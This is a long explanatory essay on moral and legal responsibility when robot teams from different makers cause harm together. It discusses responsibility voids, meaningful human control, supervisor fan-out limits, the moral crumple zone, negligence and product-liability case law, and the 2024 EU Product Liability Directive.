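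Suppose that the rejection was a mistake. Any change to one expert's vote could have backfired, depending on how her colleagues voted. For example, if one colleague had voted yes on both surplus and need, and the other yes on need alone, her actual vote would have led to adoption, but denying that there would be a surplus would have led to rejection. None of the experts had a safer option, so none is responsible by Duijf and Van De Putte's definition.

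This is a strange verdict on three people who unanimously gave the answers that led to the rejection. It assumes that the experts have no idea how their colleagues will vote, and the definition ignores what they wanted to happen. The example is still useful because it shows what kind of rule allows voids. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that, if tactical voting is allowed, voids cannot arise when a given answer always pushes the decision in the same direction, as in the hiring committee. Giving way at a doorway, by contrast, helps if the other robot goes first but does harm if the other robot also waits.

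Braham and van Hees prove that, unless one person can dictate the outcome, no procedure can guarantee both that someone is always responsible for every feature of the outcome and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same features. They would rather give up the second guarantee than allow voids. In the original warehouse case, this could mean that the operator answers for the robots being in the aisle and the integrator for how they behaved when they met there.

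Braham and van Hees have become more worried about responsibility voids, cases in which no one is to blame for a collective harm. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they called it too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. By 2018 they conceded that their reasons for playing down voids were not very convincing outside committees. They mention sharecroppers in India, whose failure to coordinate one economist regards as a source of poverty. Robots from different makers are closer to the sharecroppers than to a committee, since nobody has given them a common procedure.

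### Was the harm foreseeable after all?

Anyone who sells a lift that learns by trial and error can predict that some passengers will sometimes wait a long time, even if nobody could have predicted that it would strand that executive on that day. Similarly, a company that sells a toy which runs around by itself should expect it to run into a child. If it is enough to foresee the type of harm, most of the examples give little support to the claim that no one is to blame. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

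This reply needs a limit, because everyone can foresee that something will go wrong. It seems fair to ask whether the foreseeable harm was specific enough to suggest a precaution. The danger that a warehouse swarm will block an exit is specific enough, since it gives an engineer a reason to test the robots at doorways. Waymo's honking cars are a harder case, because it was easy to predict that a car would sometimes honk in a crowded parking lot, but less obvious that the cars would keep setting one another off. A one-night trial with a full lot would probably have revealed the problem.

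A company that cannot predict what its robots will do may be at fault for switching them on. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) argue that raising the probability of harm is itself a ground for responsibility, separate from causing the harm. In one of their examples, two agents can each run a costly test for a failed component, and the second does not know whether the first has done so. If both skip the test, they miss the failure. A robot maker and an integrator could easily do the same, each assuming that the other had tested the robots together. Hiller and colleagues deliberately leave expectations about other people's choices out of their calculations so that agents cannot use this excuse.

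Some risks are worth taking, though. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who is wrongly told they have cancer suffers distress, but it is hard to say who did wrong. Matthias also thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic. That may be true for society as a whole, but a warehouse operator can usually slow its robots down, use fewer of them or keep people out of the aisles while the robots are working.

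Other critics think the gap never existed. An officer who can send a weapon or hold it back has control over whether it kills anyone, even if the weapon chooses its own route and target. An operator who decides whether people and robots share an aisle has similar control. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what a weapon does. Michael Robillard goes furthest, concluding in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us".

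The fact that there are people behind every machine does not show that any of them behaved badly. Schulzke's solution also works best inside a single hierarchy such as an army, which can trace an order up through its ranks. Two robot makers, an integrator and a site owner have no common superior.

A harm for which nobody is to blame may also be an ordinary accident. Matthias himself describes one that involves no learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that such accidents also happen in war, but he objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause.

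By that standard, one freak accident in a well-run warehouse would be bad luck. It would be more worrying if robots kept injuring workers and the operator blamed an unforeseeable interaction each time, but that excuse would fail after the first few injuries, because the operator could then foresee more of the same kind. A gap in blame is therefore most likely when a type of harm is new. It would last only if the robots kept causing new types of harm or people did not learn of earlier accidents elsewhere.

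### Four gaps instead of one

Blame is only one of the things that can be missing after an accident. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which Longo applies to drone swarms that work with people:

- In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why a decision came about.
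- In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public bodies.
- In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

The objections to Matthias and Sparrow mostly concern culpability, and they leave few cases in which no one is culpable, mainly new kinds of harm that arise from a reasonable risk. They are less help in explaining what happened. An engineer who foresaw that robots might collide may still be unable to explain why one of them turned left. As Matthias points out, a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. In a swarm, the explanation may also depend on the exact timing of many robots' moves, which nobody can reconstruct without good records.

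The public accountability gap can exist even when the company knows exactly what went wrong, and better engineering would not close it. Wuhan still seems to have such a gap. A regulator with the power to demand answers can help, as California's did with Waymo.

The active responsibility gap affects all the others. After an accident, it is much harder to blame anyone for not testing two robots together if that was nobody's job, even if someone should have done it. Many people hope to close this gap by keeping a human in meaningful control, but a supervisor in name only will not close it.

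### Could the group itself be to blame?

Even if no individual is to blame, the group might be. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it forms a picture of its surroundings, has goals, and acts on that picture to pursue them. To be responsible for what it does, an agent must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

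On a generous reading, some robot teams are agents. Robots that divide tasks by auction, for example, end up with something like a shared plan. The case is weaker for the Bristol robots, since each one followed its own formula. But neither group could judge whether it is wrong to block a fire exit, and adding more robots of the same kind would not change that, so a swarm of this sort is no more to blame than a single robot.

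A company meets the conditions much more easily. Its staff gather evidence, its managers set goals, and it has procedures for changing what it does. When Waymo's cars woke the neighbours, the company could consider the complaints and change the software. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents, although they think this ultimately comes down to the people inside them. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Pettit thinks a group can be responsible when its members are not, and warns that exempting groups from responsibility would allow abuses.

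Blaming the company makes most sense when the fault lies in how it organised its work. The lack of a second check at Lake Eola was a failing of Sky Elements as a company, even if no single employee was responsible for introducing one. But a company can take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm, and then it deserves no more blame than a careful individual would.

The parties in the warehouse case do not together form an agent, because they have no common goals and no way of making decisions together. Some philosophers would still blame a loose collection of people who could have prevented a harm by organising themselves but did not. Two makers who knew that their robots would share an aisle, and never agreed which robot should go first, might fit that description. It is hard to say how much blame each maker would bear for their joint failure to organise. Blame would be much easier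 to place if one party, most naturally the integrator, had agreed beforehand to test the robots together.

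## Can one supervisor answer for robots too many to watch?

The usual way to make someone answerable for a robot team is to name a supervisor. In American drone shows, for example, one remote pilot is in command even if 500 drones are flying. A supervisor may notice a danger that no programmer thought of, and investigators have a specific person to question after an accident. Adding a supervisor is also cheap, because the operator doesn't have to change the robots.

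However, a supervisor cannot fairly answer for a harm they had no chance to prevent. Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight: power to affect what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The last two are up to the supervisor, who should be sober and paying attention. The first two depend mostly on the employer. A supervisor needs to know what the robots are doing and how they behave when they meet, and needs enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. The supervisor also needs authority to halt the work without first asking a manager, and controls that reach the robots and leave them somewhere safe. If any of these is missing, the supervisor may have little control.

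### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments have demanded that people stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, but they were slow to explain what would count as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition that is also meant for civilian machines such as driverless cars. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options to control very much.

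Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing. To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond dependably to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of its photographs of wolves had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

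The robots in the warehouse case had a similar defect. They had to be kept out of the aisle because they could endanger people, but they responded to the map rather than to that danger. They would have seemed under control as long as the map was correct.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Although nobody intends any misuse, the condition is not met because no one has both kinds of understanding.

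This could easily happen with a robot team. A maker's engineers may know exactly how their robot moves in a narrow aisle but consider accidents on site the operator's responsibility. The supervisor expects to answer for accidents but may never have seen robots from two makers meet in one. The person most likely to meet the condition is an engineer at the integrator who has tested the robots together and signed the approval.

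Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robots live. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control can also come from earlier decisions and from changes to the place where the machines work. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. A warehouse operator could lock robots out of any aisle with a person in it, which would protect people whether the warehouse had six robots or 600.

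Longo objects that accounts of this kind presuppose a person who can always intervene with full awareness of the situation. Many supervisors' jobs do assume this, but the criticism is less fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who explicitly deny that control requires direct intervention. A greater difficulty for robot teams is how much the responsible person has to understand. An engineer can know that robots might block a doorway, but nobody can list every way 60 robots might obstruct one another.

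### How many robots can one person manage?

Researchers who study how people work with robots call this number the fan-out. Suppose that a robot can work for 120 seconds before it needs attention, and that attending to it takes 10 seconds. While the first robot works, the supervisor has time to attend to 12 others, which makes 13 robots in all. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the general formula:

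fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working at its best again.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich get the same number by dividing 1 by the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, in this case 10 seconds out of every 130. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replace neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot can work effectively before it needs a new command.

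Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, and it holds only if the robots are identical and independent. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot can be left alone for as long as the supervisor needs to attend to all the others. If one of the 13 robots could run unattended for only 60 seconds, the team would fail this test, because attending to the other 12 takes 120 seconds. A team that included that robot could have at most seven members.

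The formula's assumption that robots are independent is a bigger problem. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent only if none can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The members of a robot team affect one another, so the formula does not strictly apply to them. For example, two robots giving way to each other at a fire exit need help at the same moment, and working out what is happening between them probably takes the supervisor longer than restarting one robot.

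Each robot also becomes harder to look after as the team grows. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the supervisor has to remember what every robot is doing and what it can do, and human memory is limited. If interaction time in the example rose from 10 seconds to 20, fan-out would fall from 13 to 7. An operator can raise fan-out by slowing the robots down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich consider this a poor solution when the aim is to reach a target quickly, but it could be a good one where people and robots share a floor.

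Experiments suggest that the formula is too optimistic. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long the supervisor thinks it can. The further apart these are, the fewer robots the person manages in practice. In the example, a nervous supervisor who checks each robot after 40 seconds could manage only five by the formula, although the robots are as capable as before. An overconfident supervisor who leaves each robot for 200 seconds would let it go wrong for 80 of those seconds.

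Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, used three experiments to test a new model of how these teams scale, and found it significantly more accurate than older models. Perkins also found that to manage a large number of robots, people need to command them in groups, but they then see less of each robot and have less control over it. A supervisor may therefore be able to keep a large team productive without being able to answer for what any one robot does.

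Hiring more supervisors only partly solves the problem. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), who studied several people supervising robots together, warn that each person may become less engaged in the task, lose track of its state, and lack trust in the system or in their colleagues. Other researchers want software to take over some of the work when sensors measuring a supervisor's brain activity or heart rate show signs of overload. Longo worries that supervisors would then lose practice in making difficult decisions but remain responsible for them.

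### When many robots need help at once

The fan-out formula assumes that robots need attention at different times. Suppose a company has 100 robots, each of which runs for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. By the formula, one person can manage 10 of them, so the company hires 10 people. If something stops all 100 robots at once, the staff can restart only 10 every 2 minutes, and the last ones will not be moving again for 20 minutes. To get every robot moving within 4 minutes, the company would need 50 people.

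Ten people might therefore be enough on every ordinary day but far too few in an emergency such as the San Francisco power cut. A company cannot show that its supervisors could cope by citing their average workload. It would need to show how long the last robot would wait in the worst event it could reasonably foresee.

A supervisor can avoid the queue by sending a single command to all the robots, but only if there is something safe for them all to do. Cars can often pull over, but at Lake Eola the pilot thought it safer not to stop the drones. Winfield and colleagues insist that people be able to intervene in a swarm. Since a swarm has no central controller, its designers have to give the supervisor some other way to reach every robot.

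### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a large automated system fails, usually because they were nearest to it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person may shield those who designed the system and decided how to run it from criticism. Longo, who applies the idea to drone swarms, warns that rules requiring a human in the loop can make this worse. Such rules may encourage supervisors to approve whatever the machine proposes, and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff.

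The official probable cause of the Lake Eola drone show accident, WDBO reports, was that the pilot had put the show centre in the wrong place, but he had no second person to check his settings and apparently too little time. After the crew restarted the fleet, nearly every drone showed green, according to the NTSB. Green evidently did not mean that the show was in the right place, and it may have reassured the pilot when he should have been worried.

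The NTSB's chair has warned against this kind of focus on one person's mistake. Homendy (2026) recalls that after a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight in January 2024, a team of Boeing factory workers drew a lot of attention within weeks. The board's final report on the accident quoted the safety expert James Reason, who held that a single error is almost never the only cause of an accident in a robust system, because several defences also have to fail. A second person at Lake Eola would have been one of those defences.

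Even so, there is a strong case for holding the pilot responsible. The centre of the show was a single setting, and checking it would have been the same job with five drones as with 500. He could have found the mistake before takeoff, so he did not have to react in seconds. The board's finding concerns this preparation, not his decision to let the show continue after the collisions. As a licensed pilot, he also had duties that did not depend on his employer's procedures. The NTSB took a similar view of a collision involving a drone filming a race. It thought the organisers could have helped, for example by defining separate operating areas, but that the pilot also had a duty to understand the risks.

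Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports this. They say a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions should find out beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for a later crash, even if they were helpless by then. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of those people failed in their duty, the responsibility may lie with that person instead. The Lake Eola pilot may have a similar excuse for not noticing that an adjustment had reached only 498 of the 500 drones, if the software did not warn him. Putting the centre in the wrong place seems harder to excuse, although time pressure counts in his favour.

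The pilot had real control over the setting that went wrong, so he was not simply a crumple zone. He would become one if people treated his mistake as the whole explanation. The board did not do so, since it also criticised the lack of an independent check. Its finding of probable cause explains the accident without deciding who deserves blame.

### What the supervisor in the warehouse case can answer for

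The supervisor in the warehouse case was watching 60 robots. If each interaction takes 10 seconds, the fan-out formula gives 60 as the limit only when each robot can run for 590 seconds, nearly ten minutes, without attention. Good warehouse robots may well manage that, so the operator did not necessarily assign the supervisor too many. But when an alarm leaves 20 seconds to act, the supervisor has to interrupt the ten-minute round to respond in time.

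Suppose that each robot sets off an alarm at random, every half hour on average, and that the supervisor spends 10 seconds on each alarm, in order of arrival. Sixty robots then produce two alarms a minute, which keep the supervisor busy a third of the time. By a standard queueing calculation, about 7 per cent of alarms will wait more than 10 seconds, leaving less than the 10 seconds needed to deal with them. Even a supervisor who never looked away would therefore be too late for roughly one dangerous alarm in 14. The real proportion would probably be higher, because robots that obstruct one another tend to set off alarms together.

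If the alarm about robots A and B came at such a moment, the supervisor deserves no blame for missing it. But if it was the only alarm on the screen, was clearly marked as urgent, and came with a button that would have stopped both robots, a supervisor who was looking at their phone would have to answer for not pressing it. The operator's bad map would not excuse that failure. Many real cases would fall in between, such as when the alarm looked just like dozens of harmless ones earlier in the shift.

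The supervisor also had duties before that shift began, such as checking whether the stop button worked and reporting if 60 robots were too many to watch. If the supervisor reported the overload and the operator changed nothing, the operator should answer for it. The supervisor cannot fairly answer for someone else's decision to put one person in charge of 60 robots, or for the integrator's failure to test A and B together. The same is true of the outdated map, unless updating it was part of the supervisor's job.

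To settle any of this, an investigator would need the alarm's time stamp and a record of what else was on the screen during those 20 seconds, what the supervisor tried to do, and whether the controls responded. Longo recommends that records include people's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Without such a record, an investigator would know that the supervisor failed to stop the robots, but not whether anyone could have.

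## Whom does civil law make pay?

The worker under the rack needs money for treatment and lost wages whether or not the supervisor could have stopped the robots. Civil law determines who must pay, which is not always the party most to blame. An injured person can argue that someone was careless, that a product was defective, or that one party is legally responsible for harm caused by another person or by a dangerous thing. Each argument is harder to make when every robot met its specification and the harm came from how the robots interacted.

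### Was anyone careless?

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that someone breached a duty of care and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Many parties can owe such a duty. For accidents with robotic snowploughs and delivery robots, a Canadian lawyer's list of such parties includes the supervisor, the city, the property owner, the manufacturer and the firm that services the sensors (Hendry, 2026, *Autonomous winter machines are here. Ontario's liability law is still catching up*). Anyone who wants to sue an Ontario city usually has to give written notice within 10 days, which leaves little time to find out whose robot was involved.

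In 1947, in a case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for carelessness. A party is careless if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing robots A and B together in a narrow aisle costs $20,000 and is sure to reveal the danger. Without the test, there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $3 million. The expected loss is $30,000, so somebody should have paid for the test.

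The formula doesn't identify who should have run the test. Either maker, the integrator or the operator could have done it. Testing one robot against nine other models would cost its maker $180,000, mostly for combinations that no customer ever buys. A court would therefore probably expect the integrator to run the test, if testing was part of its job.

A maker could be liable for failing to test its robots against competitors' robots even if nobody in the industry does so. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

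In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) worries more about foreseeability than about any other part of a negligence claim. Courts ask whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. Asaro fears that harm caused by machines that keep learning will meet none of these tests. However, courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and robots knocking over a rack is an ordinary kind of warehouse accident. Negligence claims more often fail because everyone took reasonable care and the accident happened anyway.

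### Was the product defective?

A victim who sues over a defective product must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. US courts recognise three kinds of defect: the product differs from its design, the design is unsafe, or the warnings are inadequate. Robots A and B met their specifications, so they did not differ from their designs. But meeting a specification does not defeat a claim that the design is unsafe, because the specification itself can be unsafe.

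In many US states, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is difficult when the harm comes from an interaction between robots, because a rule about which robot goes first doesn't help robot A unless B's maker adopts it too. The worker would have a better case proposing a change that A's maker could have made alone, such as a sensor that stops the robot when it touches a rack.

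In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court considered the death of a sailor who had been exposed to asbestos while working around valves and pumps on a warship. The asbestos came from parts and insulation supplied by companies other than the makers of the valves and pumps. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination. This rule would not protect the maker of a robot that pushed the rack. The maker would have a much better defence if its robot had only stood in the aisle and another robot had swerved into the rack to avoid it.

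### Answering for a person, an animal or a thing

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In Asaro's example, an employer pays if a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but not if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend. An operator would likewise have to pay for a supervisor who ignored an alarm or a technician who forgot to update the map.

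An operator would not have to pay for harm caused by its robots under vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for a wrong committed by another, because a robot cannot commit a wrong. A legislature could treat robots as if they were employees, so that the operator paid whenever a robot did something that would be careless in a person. Even then, the operator might not have to pay if each robot's behaviour was reasonable on its own and only the combination was dangerous.

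Strict liability for dangerous things avoids this difficulty. The keeper of a tiger must pay for any harm it does after escaping, even if it acts together with another tiger. Asaro discusses a proposal to class some robots with wild animals and others with domestic ones, whose keepers face ordinary liability. He asks how anyone could tell that a robot was tame and would stay tame. He also expects strict liability to slow the spread of useful machines, because their owners would face a large and uncertain risk. That objection is weaker for a warehouse operator with years of accident records than for the first company to fly a swarm over a city. Under current US law, however, a court probably would not class warehouse robots as abnormally dangerous, any more than it would forklift trucks.

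French law goes further by making whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing pay for the harm it causes, without proof of fault. The rule covers ordinary objects as well as dangerous ones. An operator that controlled both robots would have to pay no matter which one pushed the rack. Control could be harder to determine if the maker directs a robot from its own servers. French courts have sometimes divided control in such situations, making the manufacturer answer for a thing's internal structure and the user for how it was used.

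### Sharing the bill

A court may find several parties liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That party can then recover the others' shares through a claim for contribution.

Suppose a court awards a worker $1 million, with $600,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the operator, 30 per cent to the integrator and 10 per cent to each maker. The worker could collect the full $1 million from A's maker, which could then claim $500,000 from the operator, $300,000 from the integrator and $100,000 from B's maker. If the integrator were bankrupt, the other companies would bear the loss instead of the worker.

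Many US states have limited this rule. In California, it now covers only financial losses, and each party pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. A worker who could collect only from A's maker would get $640,000, which is all $600,000 for financial losses plus a tenth of the $400,000 for pain and suffering. Florida abolished joint and several liability for negligence in 2006, so the worker would get only $100,000 there. The mother of the boy at Lake Eola therefore has a good reason to sue everyone involved in the show, because she could lose the share of damages matching any fault a jury assigned to a party she left out.

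Asaro points out that under joint and several liability, victims pursue the defendant with the most money, whatever its share of the fault. He expects large manufacturers to respond by stopping customers from modifying their robots. A manufacturer might also refuse to let its robots work beside other companies' robots in the same warehouse. This would mean fewer untested combinations of robots, but it would also tie each customer to one supplier.

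### When the victim cannot show who did it

The usual test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, seems to rule out both robots as causes in the warehouse case, since either push alone was enough. The Minnesota Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 1920, in a claim against a railway whose engine had started a fire that merged with other fires and burned the plaintiff's property. It held the railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fires would have done the same damage alone. That rule fits the two pushes almost exactly.

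A different problem arises if only one robot pushed the rack and nobody knows which. In three well-known decisions, courts relaxed the requirement to prove causation in situations like this.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California fired at a bird in the direction of a third hunter, and shot hit him in the eye and lip. He could not prove whose gun had injured his eye. The California Supreme Court held that since both men had been careless, each had to prove that he had not caused the injury, and if neither could, both were liable for all of it. The rule would carry over to robots A and B if both makers had been careless or had sold defective robots. It would not help the worker against two makers who did nothing wrong. The worker would not need the rule if both robots came from the same maker and had the same defect, because it would then not matter which one had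 pushed.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she attributed to her mother's use of the drug during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The California court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

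Dividing liability by market share works because errors even out over many victims. A company with 20 per cent of the market pays a fifth of every claim, which should come to about as much as paying in full for the fifth of victims it harmed. Errors can't even out when there is only a single accident in one warehouse. Robots from different makers are also not interchangeable the way pills are. Using market shares might make sense if thousands of similar courier robots from several makers caused many small injuries that nobody could trace.

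In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had each wrongly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Medical science could not establish whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a victim need only show that an employer had materially increased the risk. In 2006, it ruled that such an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament restored full liability that year, but only for mesothelioma.

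The *Fairchild* exception could help a claimant when several operators had each carelessly added to the same danger. But British courts have kept it narrow, and it exists because nobody knows how to trace a tumour to one employer's asbestos. A decent log would show which robot touched a rack, so a court might well hesitate to relax the rules of proof when the parties could have kept that evidence.

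An older decision, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), deals more directly with missing evidence. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the California Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. A worker facing six companies that hold all the data is in a similar position, but later courts have seldom applied the decision outside medicine.

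### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules with connected machines in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. The version legislators passed, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also contains recitals, which explain how the legislators meant courts to read the articles.

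Software is now a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer supplied or approved it. A scheduler that authorises robots' routes would probably qualify. Information alone is not a product, so an outdated map kept by the operator would probably fall outside the rules. A map service run by the robot maker, however, could be a component. The rules also exempt free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its robots is liable for it.

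Internet access is not a component either, but the recitals state that a product could be defective if it relies on a connection and does not stay safe when the connection fails. If press reports about Wuhan are accurate, this would be the obvious claim to bring over a similar stoppage in Europe.

Under the European directive, a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. An operator that builds its own robots or fleet software, as Amazon does, could therefore be liable as one. Most operators buy their robots, though, and the directive does not make them liable merely for running the robots.

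#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This greatly weakens Matthias's argument about learning machines, at least on compensation.

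The most important provision for robot teams is Article 7(2)(d), which requires the court to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on a product of "other products that can be expected to be used together with the product". A robot can therefore be defective because of what it does around other robots, even if it is safe alone and meets its specification. This applies only to effects the maker could expect. A company that sells a robot for mixed warehouses should expect it to share aisles with other makers' robots, but perhaps not with a model that came out five years later.

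Even then, the first maker may still be responsible. Under the directive, a product remains within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update its software, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by a bad update or by the lack of one needed for safety. If a new version of B's software made encounters with B dangerous, A's maker might have to update A as well. But the directive does not make A's maker liable for B's software as a component merely because the two robots can connect.

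A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence would be hard to use for a blocked fire exit, since Hunt and Hauert named that danger in 2020. Countries may drop the defence under certain conditions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists Germany and the Netherlands among those that intend to keep it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

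#### Getting evidence and proving the case

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from its data, such as a timeline of two robots' movements.

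The rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. That could be a serious gap for robot teams. If the worker sues only the two makers but the operator holds the alarm records and the map, a French or German court would have to use national rules to obtain them. National laws will also differ in what courts can order defendants to do. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents, whereas Finland's lets them order only how a party presents existing evidence and excludes fines for refusing.

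In several situations, the court must presume part of the victim's case unless the defendant can disprove it:

- It must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Failing to equip a product with a log that the law requires counts as breaking such a rule.
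- It must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It must presume a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the victim shows that the point in question is likely.

The last of these could help most with robot teams, because the victim does not have to explain how the AI works. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had already made defects easier to prove. In a 2017 vaccine case described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, it let national courts infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. In 2015, it had held that a pacemaker could be defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. By similar reasoning, a worker might cite collisions between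 the same two models at other sites.

The presumption is less useful when it is unclear which of two robots caused the harm. If both are equally likely to have caused it, it is hard to show that either is the likely cause. The directive does not define "likely", and it contains no equivalent of *Summers v. Tice*, so the answer would depend on national law.

#### Several liable companies

Companies liable for the same damage under the directive are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party was also at fault, though it can try to recover money from other liable companies afterwards. It also cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract. A list of accepted risks in a taxi app, like Apollo Go's, would therefore be no defence to such a claim in Europe.

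A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree to waive its right to recover money from that firm. The German and Slovak drafts omit this provision, and Germany's government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

The directive covers losses such as injury and death, but not damage to property used exclusively for business. Ocado, for example, could not have used it to claim for a burnt grid.

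#### When it applies, and where

The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market, or go into use without being sold, after 8 December 2026. In the original text, they applied only after 9 December. Because the 1985 law continues only for products marketed before 9 December, a robot first sold on that day would have fallen under neither law. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

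A warehouse may therefore have robots under both sets of rules for years. If A came onto the market in 2025 and B in 2027, the worker would get the new law's help with evidence against B's maker but not against A's. A major change to A's software after the new law begins to apply might bring A under it, because the European Union treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

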